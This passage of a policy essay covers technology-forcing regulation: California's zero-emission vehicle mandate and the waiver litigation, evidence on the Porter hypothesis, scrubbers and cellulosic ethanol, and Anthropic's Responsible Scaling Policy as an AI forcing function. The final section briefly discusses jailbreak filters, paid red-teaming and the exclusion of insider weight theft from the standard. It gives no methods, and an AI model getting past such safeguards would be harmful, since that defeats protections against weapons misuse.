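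The mandate probably helped hybrids as well. A hybrid needs much less battery capacity than an electric car, so battery cost matters less. Anderman and colleagues had "little doubt" that work on electric-car batteries had directly and substantially benefited hybrid batteries. In *Brief Assessment of Improvements in EV Battery Technology*, a 2003 update for the Board, Anderman found that companies were working less on electric-car batteries and more on hybrid batteries.

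It is harder to say how much of this progress came from the mandate, because governments were also paying for research. The American carmakers formed their battery consortium in January 1991, about four months after the Board's vote. The National Research Council reports that the consortium's first phase cost $189 million, half of it from the federal government, and that the second would cost about $106 million. The evidence that the mandate trained engineers is weaker. Collantes and Sperling's interviews suggest that GM learned a good deal from the Impact about managing new technology and combining the work of its divisions, but GM had begun that project before the mandate.

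The Board had good reason to give partial credit because it could measure how much pollution a cleaner petrol car avoided, and because hybrids used batteries and motors that electric cars would later need. A regulator that gave AI developers partial credit for weaker safety evidence would need similar reasons to think that the evidence reduced the risk or brought full assurance closer.

In 2000 the battery panel thought a breakthrough that would make advanced batteries much cheaper was unlikely in the next six to eight years. Over the longer term, it expected hybrid sales to lead to further improvements in batteries. It thought better batteries, lighter cars and better electric drives might together make electric cars "a widely accepted product".

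## 2004 to 2026: electric cars spread and California's mandate is revived and contested

California's original mandate required zero-emission vehicles to make up 10 per cent of new cars in 2003. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery for short trips and on petrol for longer ones, first passed that share in 2021. In between, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) rewrote the mandate several times, lithium-ion batteries became far cheaper, and governments in the United States and China paid people to buy electric cars. It is therefore hard to say how much the mandate contributed to this growth.

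### From 7,500 cars to all of them

In 2007 five experts reported to CARB on batteries, hydrogen storage and fuel cells. According to CARB's *ARB Hears Progress Report on Technology for Zero-Emission Vehicles*, they had visited developers around the world and seen confidential company data. They found steady progress, but thought that mass-market ZEVs still needed significant research and investment. The Board's chair, Robert Sawyer, stressed that carmakers were meeting their quotas on time. That proved little, because the fuel-cell option required the large carmakers to build only about 250 cars between them by the 2008 model year.

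In 2008 the Board cut its planned requirement for the next stage, 2012 to 2014, from 25,000 fuel-cell cars to 7,500 ZEVs of any kind, and let carmakers make up the difference with about 58,000 plug-in hybrids. It also told its staff to redesign the programme for 2015 and later, according to *California*, a guide to the mandate on the Transport Policy website.

Batteries then overtook hydrogen. The electric Nissan Leaf and the Chevrolet Volt, a plug-in hybrid, reached buyers in California in December 2010, and Tesla's Model S followed in 2012. CARB had expected fuel cells to lead, but its rule remained open to any car without exhaust emissions, so carmakers could still use batteries.

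The Advanced Clean Cars programme of 2012 set quotas that rose from 4.5 per cent for 2018 models to 22 per cent for 2025 models, counted in credits instead of cars. In 2020 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered that all new passenger cars sold in the state be zero-emission by 2035, and the Board made this a rule in 2022, according to CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline*. The new quota began at 35 per cent of 2026 models. Plug-in hybrids with a real-world electric range of about 50 miles could meet up to a fifth of it.

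| Year | CARB's decision | Typical battery pack cost per kilowatt-hour | Share of new Californian cars, including plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Expert review | Over $1,000 | Close to zero |
| 2012 | 22 per cent in credits by 2025 | About $700 | 1 to 2 per cent |
| 2022 | 100 per cent by 2035 | About $150 | 18.8 per cent |

The 2007 cost comes from *Rapidly falling costs of battery packs for electric vehicles*, a 2015 paper by Björn Nykvist and Måns Nilsson that compiled published estimates. The later figures come from industry surveys by the research company BloombergNEF, so they are only roughly comparable with the 2007 cost. Average prices, not adjusted for inflation, reached the American carmakers' old target of $150 around 2020. BloombergNEF put the average at $108 in 2025.

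The 1990 rule therefore required a better battery than anyone had, whereas the 2022 rule mainly required carmakers to find many more buyers for plug-in cars. Almost a fifth of buyers were already choosing one by 2022.

### How ZEV credits work

Under the rules for 2018 to 2025 models, an electric car earned credits according to its range in a city driving test:

credits per car = 0.5 + (range in miles ÷ 100), up to a maximum of 4

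A car with a range of 250 miles earned 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 credits. Plug-in hybrids earned much less. One that could go only 10 to 20 miles on its battery earned about half a credit.

Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars in California in the 2025 model year. Its quota is 22 per cent, so it owes 22,000 credits, of which at least 16,000 must come from true ZEVs. It sells 4,000 electric cars with a 250-mile range and earns 12,000 credits, which leaves it 10,000 short. It could:

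- sell about 3,330 more of the same electric cars;
- use credits saved from earlier years;
- cover up to 6,000 of the missing credits with plug-in hybrids;
- buy 10,000 credits, which would cost $20 million at an invented price of $2,000 each.

If it did none of these, it could face a penalty of $5,000 for each missing credit, or $50 million.

A company that sold 50,000 cars in the state, all electric with the same range, would earn 150,000 credits and owe 11,000. It could sell the other 139,000 credits.

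In the first quarter of 2013, Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, $11 million, after selling $68 million of ZEV credits. Without them it would have lost about $57 million. Its ZEV credit sales for the year were about $130 million, most of it paid by companies that would soon compete with it.

Tesla's later credit income was much larger, but it came from several governments' programmes. In 2020, its first profitable year, Tesla earned $1.58 billion from credits of all kinds and made a net profit of $721 million. Its credit income of $2.76 billion in 2024 also included credits under federal and European rules, so neither figure measures what California's mandate was worth to the company.

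The quota had also become modest. A carmaker whose electric cars all had a 250-mile range could meet the 22 per cent credit requirement if they made up about 7.3 per cent of its sales. CARB's staff had expected about 15 per cent, probably because they assumed shorter ranges and more plug-in hybrids. The actual share in 2024 was about 25 per cent. Some carmakers still needed to buy credits, but the quota cannot explain why the market as a whole exceeded it by so much.

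### Did the mandate cause today's electric cars?

The mandate's supporters can point to Tesla in 2013, when the company was small and the credits turned its loss into a profit, and to cars that carmakers would not have built otherwise. In 2014 Sergio Marchionne, the head of Fiat Chrysler, asked people not to buy the electric Fiat 500e because the company lost $14,000 on each one. But the Fiat is better evidence that the mandate got electric cars built than that it improved the technology, because a company that wants to sell as few electric cars as the law allows has little reason to spend heavily on improving them.

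The crucial component of electric cars, the lithium-ion battery, came from consumer electronics. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, and makers of camcorders, laptops and phones paid for years of improvement. Tesla's first car, the Roadster of 2008, ran on more than 6,800 small cells of the kind used in laptops. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Micah Ziegler, Juhyun Song and Jessika Trancik, 2021) attributes 54 per cent of the fall in cell costs between the late 1990s and the early 2010s to public and private research and development, and 30 per cent to economies of scale. Electric cars were a small part of battery demand for most of that period, so California's quotas can have contributed little to the economies of scale. They may have motivated some of the research, but the study does not divide research by motive.

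**Chinese industrial policy** probably did the most to expand production after that. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that China gave its electric-car industry about $230 billion in support between 2009 and 2023. In 2024 Chinese buyers took more than 11 million of the 17 million electric cars and plug-in hybrids sold worldwide, while Californians bought fewer than 400,000. California had some indirect influence, because the credit system China adopted in 2017 borrowed from the ZEV mandate.

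Federal money helped carmakers and their customers. The Department of Energy lent Tesla $465 million in 2010 to produce the Model S, and buyers could claim a tax credit of up to $7,500. *The Market for Electric Vehicles* (Shanjun Li and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the tax credit accounted for about 40 per cent of American sales of electric cars and plug-in hybrids from 2011 to 2013, partly because more cars led to more charging stations, which led to more sales. *What does an electric vehicle replace?* (Jianwei Xing, Benjamin Leard and Shanjun Li, 2021) found a smaller effect for 2014, when the credit raised sales by 29 per cent and 70 per cent of the money went to households that would have bought an electric car anyway.

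Tesla's own strategy also mattered. The company started with an expensive sports car, whose buyers would accept a costly battery, then used the proceeds to develop cheaper models and built its own network of fast chargers. Any carmaker could have earned the same credits, but most established carmakers built short-range electric cars in small numbers.

None of these studies isolates the mandate's effect, which would be difficult to do. States that adopted California's quotas often gave buyers rebates as well, so the effects of the two policies are hard to separate. Carmakers also sold many of the same models everywhere, so a comparison between states would miss much of the mandate's effect. It is also impossible to know whether Tesla would have found the money elsewhere in 2013.

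Most likely, the mandate brought electric cars to market somewhat sooner, chiefly by helping Tesla through a weak period, but caused only a small part of the fall in battery costs. There is much stronger evidence that the exhaust limits brought the catalytic converter to market. The history of electric cars shows that progress made after a rule is adopted can have other causes. If AI developers eventually learn to give good safety assurance, some of the methods may likewise come from work that no safety rule prompted.

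### The California waiver

Federal law normally stops states from setting their own emission rules for new vehicles. Since 1967 California has been able to ask for a waiver, partly because it had begun regulating vehicle pollution before the federal government did. In a September 2026 opinion, *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, federal judge Howell quotes a senator who said in 1967 that the state would "act as a testing agent" for the country.

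California must determine that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA can then refuse a waiver only on one of these grounds:

- California's determination was arbitrary.
- The state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards are inconsistent with the section of the Clean Air Act that requires enough lead time to develop the technology.

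The EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers and fully refused only one. Since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's rules. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. CARB estimated that states following its standards accounted for about 40 per cent of new light vehicles registered in the country.

The EPA's position on a waiver for the ZEV mandate changed with the president. It granted one for Advanced Clean Cars in January 2013 under President Obama, withdrew the ZEV part in 2019 under President Trump, and restored it in 2022 under President Biden. In December 2024, a month before Trump returned to office, the EPA granted a waiver for the 2035 rule. Some documents date this waiver to 2025 because the official notice appeared on 6 January of that year.

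In February 2025 the EPA sent the waiver to Congress, along with two others for trucks, instead of withdrawing it directly, the approach the Trump administration took in 2019. The agency relied on the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress cancel a federal agency's rule by a simple majority in each house, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. The EPA had always treated a waiver as an order about one state, which the act does not cover. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, and the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, both agreed with that earlier view. The Senate adopted its own interpretation of the procedure and narrowly voted to cancel all three waivers. Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025.

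When Congress cancels a rule this way, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a new law allows it. A later president would therefore find this cancellation much harder to reverse than an ordinary withdrawal like the one Biden reversed in 2022.

### Lawsuits, replacement rules and sales

California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, their main argument is that the EPA relabelled the waivers as rules to give Congress a pretext. They also argue that the resolutions violate the separation of powers and states' rights.

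The government asked the court to dismiss the case. At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam said that some of the claims faced "a significant challenge", according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. An earlier appeals court ruling had rejected a challenge to another resolution under the same act. But *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* (Vadum, 2026) reports that Gilliam also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted. In July an appeals court held that three trade groups for carmakers and dealers were entitled to join the case. The suit was still pending in September.

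In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, granted between 2009 and 2024, including the one for Advanced Clean Cars. Carmakers already complied with these older standards. The standards still mattered because California could fall back on them if it lost the new ones, as Reichmuth (2026) explains in *Why the EPA Is Attacking California’s Clean Car Standards (Again)*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

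California won the first ruling in that dispute on 2 September, when Judge Beryl Howell ordered the EPA to do what it could to restore the position that existed before June. She wrote that the EPA could not "say one thing to Congress" and ignore the consequences of describing the waivers as rules. Lawmakers had been preparing to vote as soon as September, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026). The order is preliminary and does not revive the 2035 rule.

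The California Air Resources Board (CARB) adopted emergency regulations in 2025 and made them permanent in 2026. They keep the state's earlier rules in force until a court settles the status of the newer ones. Carmakers can choose between the older and newer exhaust standards, but a company that meets only the older ones risks a court reviving the newer ones. Two oil industry associations, WSPA and AFPM, object that CARB is also extending the older ZEV quotas past their intended end date. Even if CARB prevails, a quota of 22 per cent in credits would force little change, because ZEV sales are already higher than most carmakers would need to meet it.

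Sales of plug-in cars in California have fallen but not collapsed. Their share of new sales reached a record 29.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, as buyers hurried to claim the federal tax credit before it ended. A year later it was 19.1 per cent, according to the California Energy Commission's *California ZEV Sales Maintain Strong Performance in Q3* (2026). Fully electric cars made up 16.3 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent nationally. Hybrids took a record 22.8 per cent of registrations in the first nine months of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *California Hybrid Market Share Hits Record as EV Registrations Decline* (2026).

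The state has partly replaced the quota with subsidies. Since August 2026 it has offered first-time buyers $3,500 off a new ZEV and $1,750 off a used one. Nearly 12,000 people had used the offer by mid-October, according to a statement from the governor's office reprinted as *Newsom* (2026). California lost the quota and the tax credit within four months of each other, so the fall in sales does not show how much the quota had raised them.

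### Keeping a rule through changes of government

The mandate has lasted through six governors of California, three from each party. CARB weakened it repeatedly, mostly because batteries were not ready, but always kept a version that it could strengthen later. The federal waiver was far less stable because it depended on an official appointed by each new president.

A requirement for AI safety assurance might need a decade of research, which would span at least two presidential elections. If the requirement depended on an agency's permission or a state law that the federal government could override, companies would have good reason to wait for the next administration. Putting it in a federal statute would help, but Congress postponed its own exhaust limits in the 1970s. Ending a rule can also be much quicker than making one. CARB spent about two years turning Newsom's order into a regulation,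 then more than two years waiting for the waiver, which Congress cancelled within six months through the 2025 resolutions.

Support from companies can make a rule more durable, though not reliably. When the EPA withdrew California's waiver in 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen, BMW and Volvo agreed with the state to keep cutting emissions. They had already invested in cleaner cars and saw demand for electric ones growing. In 2025 General Motors and Toyota lobbied for relief from California's quota for electric cars, which was 35 per cent for 2026 models. Electric cars' share of the market had stalled at about 25 per cent. Carmakers were evidently more willing to defend a rule they could meet at a profit.

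Electric cars also had customers by the time the quota lapsed, so carmakers kept selling them. But the companies that buy AI models may not insist on safety assurance, in which case developers could stop producing it as soon as the law stops requiring it.

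## 1991 to 2026: the evidence on whether regulation causes innovation

Economists have tried to measure regulation's effect on innovation by comparing many firms, industries and years, because no single history, such as that of electric cars, can show how much innovation would have happened without a rule. Most of them have been testing the Porter hypothesis, which Michael Porter of Harvard Business School put forward in *Scientific American* in 1991. Porter argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules push companies to innovate and can make them more competitive. Similar arguments date back to the 1800s, according to *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), but Porter brought them into mainstream debate.

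### The 1995 exchange

*Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) sets out the full argument. It treats pollution as a sign of waste, since a factory that lets a solvent evaporate has paid for that solvent. When regulations made Dow Chemical close some wastewater ponds, for example, the company spent $250,000 redesigning its production process and saved $2.4 million a year. The paper calls such savings "innovation offsets".

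Porter and van der Linde argue that companies miss profitable changes like Dow's because managers have limited attention and incomplete information, so they overlook savings until something makes them look. They cite an EPA lighting programme in which nearly 80 per cent of projects paid for themselves within two years, though companies had not carried them out before joining. This is good evidence that companies overlook savings, but the programme was voluntary, so it doesn't show that compulsion is needed to make them look.

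Their broadest evidence came from INFORM, an environmental research group, which examined 181 waste-reduction measures at 29 chemical plants. Only one had raised net costs. But the plants had chosen to adopt these measures, so the survey left out any that managers had rejected as too expensive. The plants also cited waste disposal costs more often than regulation as a motive. Porter and van der Linde acknowledged that no list of cases could prove that companies can always innovate.

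Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that offsets were special cases and tiny compared with the cost of controlling pollution. Americans spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, and the estimated offsets were less than $2 billion, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*. When Palmer and her co-authors asked environmental managers at Dow and other companies that Porter and van der Linde had praised, the managers agreed that some rules had paid for themselves but said that regulation as a whole was a significant net cost.

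Porter and van der Linde objected, fairly, to such figures because companies record what they spend on compliance more carefully than what they save. But they had no alternative to the $2 billion total, and the true savings would have to be more than fifty times higher to cover the cost.

Part of the disagreement was about what the hypothesis claimed. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer separated three versions:

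- **Weak:** regulation induces some innovation.
- **Narrow:** flexible rules, such as performance standards, induce more innovation than prescriptive ones.
- **Strong:** the gains from innovation exceed the cost of compliance.

### Tests across many firms

Jaffe and Palmer tested the weak version on American manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991. They compared what each industry spent on pollution control with its later research spending and patents. When compliance costs rose by 1 per cent, research and development spending rose by about 0.15 per cent, but patents did not change significantly.

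One reason may be that Jaffe and Palmer counted only the regulated industries' patents. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell point out in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (2005) that this leaves out suppliers, which often do the inventing, as Engelhard did with the catalytic converter. ITIF's *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019) reports an estimate that counting only regulated firms can understate induced innovation by 71 per cent.

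A 1996 study by Jean Lanjouw and Ashoka Mody did find that patents followed pollution spending by about two years. But its search for industrial air pollution patents missed almost 94 per cent of the sulphur dioxide control patents that Taylor and her colleagues later found. Neither study's patent result is therefore very reliable.

*Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie et al., 2011) tested all three versions with a 2003 survey of about 4,200 factories in seven countries. Managers reported how strict their regulation was, whether they had a budget for environmental research, and how the business was doing. Stricter regulation was associated with more environmental research, which supports the weak version. Support for the narrow version was mixed. The research seemed to improve business results, but not by enough to offset the direct cost of regulation, which contradicts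 the strong version. The data are managers' own reports from a single year, so it is hard to establish what caused what.

The best evidence on causation comes from the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005 and makes large plants hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. Because the market covers only plants above a certain size, one company can be regulated while a similar one is not. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared such companies in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016) and found that the market raised regulated companies' low-carbon patents by up to 10 per cent. Their other patents did not fall, which suggests they were not simply moving engineers from one kind of research to another. But regulated companies hold few of Europe's low-carbon patents, so the total rose by less than 1 per cent. The study also doesn't directly test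 technology-forcing, because the carbon market puts a price on pollution and doesn't require technology that does not yet exist.

The broadest review of the strong version is a 2018 meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb, which pooled more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications on regulation and competitiveness. The most common result was no significant effect. Studies of countries or regions were more likely to find positive effects than studies of firms. This counts against both Porter's claim that regulation will usually pay and industry's warnings that it will be ruinous.

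### Patents for cleaner and safer cars

Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on the two American car programmes. They collected 2,108 patents on emission control and 6,357 on car safety, nominally for 1968 to 1998, although their safety regression runs from 1965 to 2000. They then asked whether patents rose after the cost of the required equipment did. In simplified form, their model is:

expected patents = exp(a + b × log(compliance cost a year earlier) + c × all car patents + year effect)

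If b is 0.356, doubling the compliance cost multiplies the expected number of patents by 2^0.356, or 1.28. The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is, and b normally has to be about twice its standard error to rule out chance.

| Patents | b (standard error) | If compliance cost doubles |
|---|---|---|
| All car safety | 0.356 (0.123) | 28 per cent more patents |
| Airbags | 0.907 (0.227) | 88 per cent more patents |
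| Seat belts | 0.386 (0.281) | No clear effect |
| All emission control | −0.085 (0.088) | No clear effect |
| Catalysts | 0.004 (0.109) | No clear effect |
| Electronic fuel control | 0.013 (0.345) | No clear effect |

These results seem surprising, since the exhaust limits changed cars much sooner than the airbag rule did. Lee and colleagues attribute them to the long gap between emission laws. Carmakers still had to put three-way converters in every car during the 1980s, so the compliance cost stayed high. But Congress set no stricter limits until 1990, so engineers had less reason to invent, and emission patents fell. Averaged over thirty years, the cost therefore appears to have no effect on patenting.

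Another reason compliance cost is a poor measure of a rule's strictness is that it falls when a company finds a cheap way to comply, making a demanding rule look lenient. In the airbag result, cost may instead make the rule look stricter than it was. Until the 1998 models, carmakers could meet the rule with automatic belts, but airbags added to the measured cost even when carmakers fitted them because customers wanted them. Rising demand could therefore have increased both the cost and the number of patents.

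The safety estimates are also fragile because compliance cost has only one value per year, and the model gives almost every year its own effect, which absorbs whatever happened that year. The estimate of b therefore depends on the few years without a separate effect.

The year effects fit the history of regulation better. With the other variables held constant, emission patents were about 4.4 times the baseline in 1976, 0.6 times in 1985, and 3.9 times in 1993. The two peaks came a few years after Congress passed the 1970 and 1990 laws, and shortly before the strictest limits were due. However, a year effect also reflects everything else that changed, such as fuel prices and the falling cost of electronics.

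A companion paper, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007), handles the gap in the 1980s better. It divides 1970 to 1998 into seven periods and estimates the effect of cost in each. The effect was positive and significant only in 1970–73 and 1990–93, when Congress was imposing stricter limits. Carmakers and suppliers both responded, and the result held among the fifteen leading patent holders after allowing for lasting differences between them. This is fairly good evidence for the weak version, although each estimate rests on about four years of costs.

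The companion paper offers only thin evidence for its further claim that the rules made American firms more inventive than their foreign rivals. Once the model includes foreign patents, the effect on American firms disappears for the 1990s and becomes marginal for the 1970s. With a three-year average of costs, it disappears for both decades. The researchers also could not tell whether companies had paid for the extra emission research by cutting other projects.

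### Sulphur scrubbers

A rise in patents shows that people were inventing, but not that the product got better. Taylor and colleagues' study of scrubbers is more convincing because it measured how well scrubbers worked and what they cost, as well as patents. A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's exhaust, usually by bringing the gas into contact with limestone and water. Power stations in London used scrubbers in 1926. The US government began funding research on sulphur control in 1955, but American power stations had only three commercial scrubbers in 1971.

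The Clean Air Act of 1970 created a national market for scrubbers. Inventors filed at most about four relevant American patents a year before the Act and at least 76 a year after it. The number of companies selling scrubbers in the United States rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s. In 1979 the EPA went further and required new coal plants to remove 70 to 90 per cent of their sulphur dioxide.

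Early scrubbers clogged so badly that workers sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Over about twenty years, the capital cost of a standard unit halved, and new units came to remove at least 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. Operating costs fell by 17 per cent each time the total electricity generated with scrubbers doubled. Much of this improvement came from experience that operators could not have gained without a rule requiring power companies to install scrubbers.

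Taylor and colleagues found that laws and expected laws explained 64 per cent of the variation in patents from 1975 to 1996, while public research spending explained almost none. The 64 per cent is probably too high, because the researchers had to judge when each law started and stopped influencing inventors. The figure was 39 per cent in a broader set of patents. Public research also mattered in ways that patent counts don't measure. The EPA paid for a test facility that the researchers call key to the scrubbers now used around the world.

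The scrubber history is a problem for Arbel's proposal to fund AI safety research first and impose a mandate later. American policy on sulphur dioxide took a similar approach before 1970 and produced few commercial inventions. Taylor and colleagues warn that governments which pay for research and wait for the technology to mature may wait a long time. But the law that followed made companies buy and improve a device that already worked, and AI safety assurance has no equivalent yet.

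Strict rules also changed what engineers worked on. Washing coal before burning it removes less than 30 per cent of the sulphur, so it could no longer meet the 1979 standard by itself, and patents on it fell steeply. A demand for strong safety assurance might similarly draw AI developers away from tests that can never provide it. The prospect of a rule sometimes encouraged invention too. Patents on sulphur control peaked in 1988, when many people expected Congress to pass an acid rain law, which it did in 1990.

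The 1990 law let power companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which makes it a test of the narrow version. Most of the improvement in scrubbers had come earlier, under less flexible rules, and many companies met the new limits by switching to low-sulphur coal. Taylor and colleagues conclude that trading did no more for innovation than traditional regulation. However, David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003) finds that new inventions before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run without making them better at removing sulphur. Inventions after 1990 did improve removal, because companies could now sell the permits they didn't need. Flexible rules may therefore affect the kind of innovation more than the amount.

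Porter and van der Linde criticised American rules for prescribing devices such as catalysts and scrubbers, which treat pollution after it has formed. They thought regulators should push companies to redesign their products and processes instead. Yet much of the best evidence that strict rules induce innovation comes from these two devices.

### A fuel that never arrived

Catalysts and scrubbers are also famous because they worked, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose half of twenty technology-forcing rules succeed, and researchers write about nine of the successes but only three of the failures. A reader would then find nine successes among twelve cases and put the success rate at 75 per cent. Nobody has a complete list of such rules, so the true rate is unknown.

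Cellulosic ethanol is one of the clearest failures. It is a motor fuel made from straw, maize stalks or wood instead of grain. By 2007, chemists had known for more than a century how to break cellulose down into sugar and ferment it, and several companies had pilot plants. That year Congress ordered fuel suppliers to use 100 million gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2010, 500 million in 2012 and 16 billion in 2022. The government also offered tax credits, grants and loan guarantees.

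The law required the EPA to lower the quota in any year when it expected production to fall short. For 2012 the agency reduced it from 500 million gallons to 8.65 million, and producers supplied about 20,000 gallons. In January 2013 the D.C. Circuit struck down the reduced figure in *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* because the EPA had deliberately made its projection optimistic to encourage the industry.

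The judges also saw a flaw in the incentive. Oil refiners had to buy the fuel or pay for credits instead, but other companies had to invent a cheap way to make it. The court summed up the government's message to those producers as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." Under the exhaust limits, by contrast, the carmakers themselves faced the penalties, and they could design the car and choose the suppliers.

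Large plants did open later, but they struggled to handle bulky, dirty crop waste and to compete with cheap oil. DuPont opened one in Iowa in 2015 that could make 30 million gallons a year, and gave it up two years later. In 2014, the EPA had decided that gas from landfills and farm waste could count towards the quota. By 2022 the quota was 630 million gallons, about 4 per cent of what Congress had planned, and gas met nearly all of it.

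Cellulosic ethanol had worked in pilot plants, so it met even the National Research Council's narrow definition of technology forcing. A prototype therefore does not guarantee that a mandate will succeed. The landfill gas decision shows that a regulator may accept a substitute when firms do not meet its original demand.

### The version that the argument for AI needs

The argument for requiring AI safety assurance does not depend on the strong version, in which regulation pays for itself. A government that wants to prevent serious harm can accept that assurance will cost developers more than it earns them. Palmer and colleagues would likewise judge a pollution rule by the benefits of a cleaner environment. Supporters of an AI rule would weaken their case by promising that the rule will pay for itself, because the evidence for such promises is poor.

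The weak version, that a rule will induce some innovation, is necessary but not sufficient, because developers would need enough innovation to meet the rule's demand, and soon enough to matter. A 10 per cent rise in patents among companies regulated under the European carbon market supports the weak version, but a similar rise in AI safety research could leave the assurance gap almost as wide as before.

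The narrow version of the Porter hypothesis is difficult to apply to AI safety because a flexible rule needs a result that the regulator can measure. Without one, the regulator may have to prescribe procedures, such as a fixed set of evaluations. Porter and van der Linde thought such rules were the least likely to produce innovation.

None of these studies tests whether regulation can produce a new method of proof. The inventions they examine either controlled pollution that engineers could already measure or protected people in crashes that engineers could stage. Grover, in *Knowledge in pollution-saving technological change*, finds that progress in reducing pollution has come more from adapting existing knowledge than from general advances in dedicated environmental technology. The record is therefore much more encouraging for AI if developers can close the assurance gap by adapting existing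 methods than if they need a new science.

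## 2023 to 2026: AI companies' own safety conditions as a forcing function

AI's closest thing to a trial of technology forcing is a rule that a company wrote for itself. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it not to train or release models above certain capability levels until it had built safeguards it then lacked. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause until safeguards were ready.

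Holden Karnofsky developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. His first aim was to create a forcing function, a commitment that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. A company that has publicly called a kind of model unsafe without a particular safeguard will be embarrassed to have the model and not the safeguard, so it should work hard to have both ready. He also hoped lawmakers would copy the practices that worked. A long voluntary pause was never one of his main aims.

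### Conditions, levels and the escape clause

The policy consisted of if-then conditions. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic needed a particular set of protections in place before going further. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its models were at ASL-2 when the policy began. ASL-3 required stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run the model. Higher levels would follow for more dangerous models.

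An exhaust limit took effect in a fixed year, regardless of carmakers' progress in research. Anthropic's deadline would arrive when its own models reached a threshold, and Anthropic judged whether they had. A company in that position can comply either by finishing its safeguards or by concluding that its models are less capable than they seem.

The policy also had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The much broader October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. One developer's lack of protections could therefore justify weaker safeguards at Anthropic,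 whereas under the exhaust limits one company's success made it harder for the others to get a delay.

### What the third level produced

Karnofsky published his account of the policy in February 2026, on the day Anthropic released the version that replaced it. He had worked on the policy full time at Anthropic since January 2025, pushed for the change for about a year and led the rewriting, so he had an interest in showing that the old policy needed replacing. But he also saw how staff responded to it, which few outsiders could.

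Karnofsky gives the policy most credit for Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its developer has tried to block. In October 2024 Anthropic was still building the protections for ASL-3, which included automatic filters on requests and answers, controls on who could use a less restricted model, and procedures for dealing with new jailbreaks. ASL-3 took effect in May 2025. He believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have protected its models so well against misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

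Researchers worked on the filters largely because of pressure from the policy, but Karnofsky thinks it mattered more that the policy coordinated everyone else. Engineers had to build the filters into the product, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and business partners had to run the same filters. These people reported to different managers and had other priorities, and the policy gave them a goal the company had publicly declared.

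This looks like technology forcing on a small scale. Anthropic set a standard it could not yet meet, and about twenty months later announced that it had met it. Nobody knows how much of this work the company would have done anyway, and Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth so much effort. Anthropic could also test the filters by paying outsiders to look for ways past them.

It was harder to prove how dangerous the model was. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky had originally expected a clear line, and thought that crossing it might alarm governments into acting. He now expects that for a long time companies will be unable to show either that their models are safe or that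 they are dangerous.

The policy had mixed effects on security. Anthropic built up its security staff and concentrated on protecting model weights. Karnofsky approves of building up the staff but worries that a few prominent measures drew effort away from many duller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. On 14 May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but when a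 company narrows a standard just as it has to meet it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is fixing a mistake in the standard or weakening it to comply.

### Why the higher levels failed

Anthropic never clearly defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, but staff generally understood them to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection by then, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same. RAND, a research institute, had judged that the highest level of security was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

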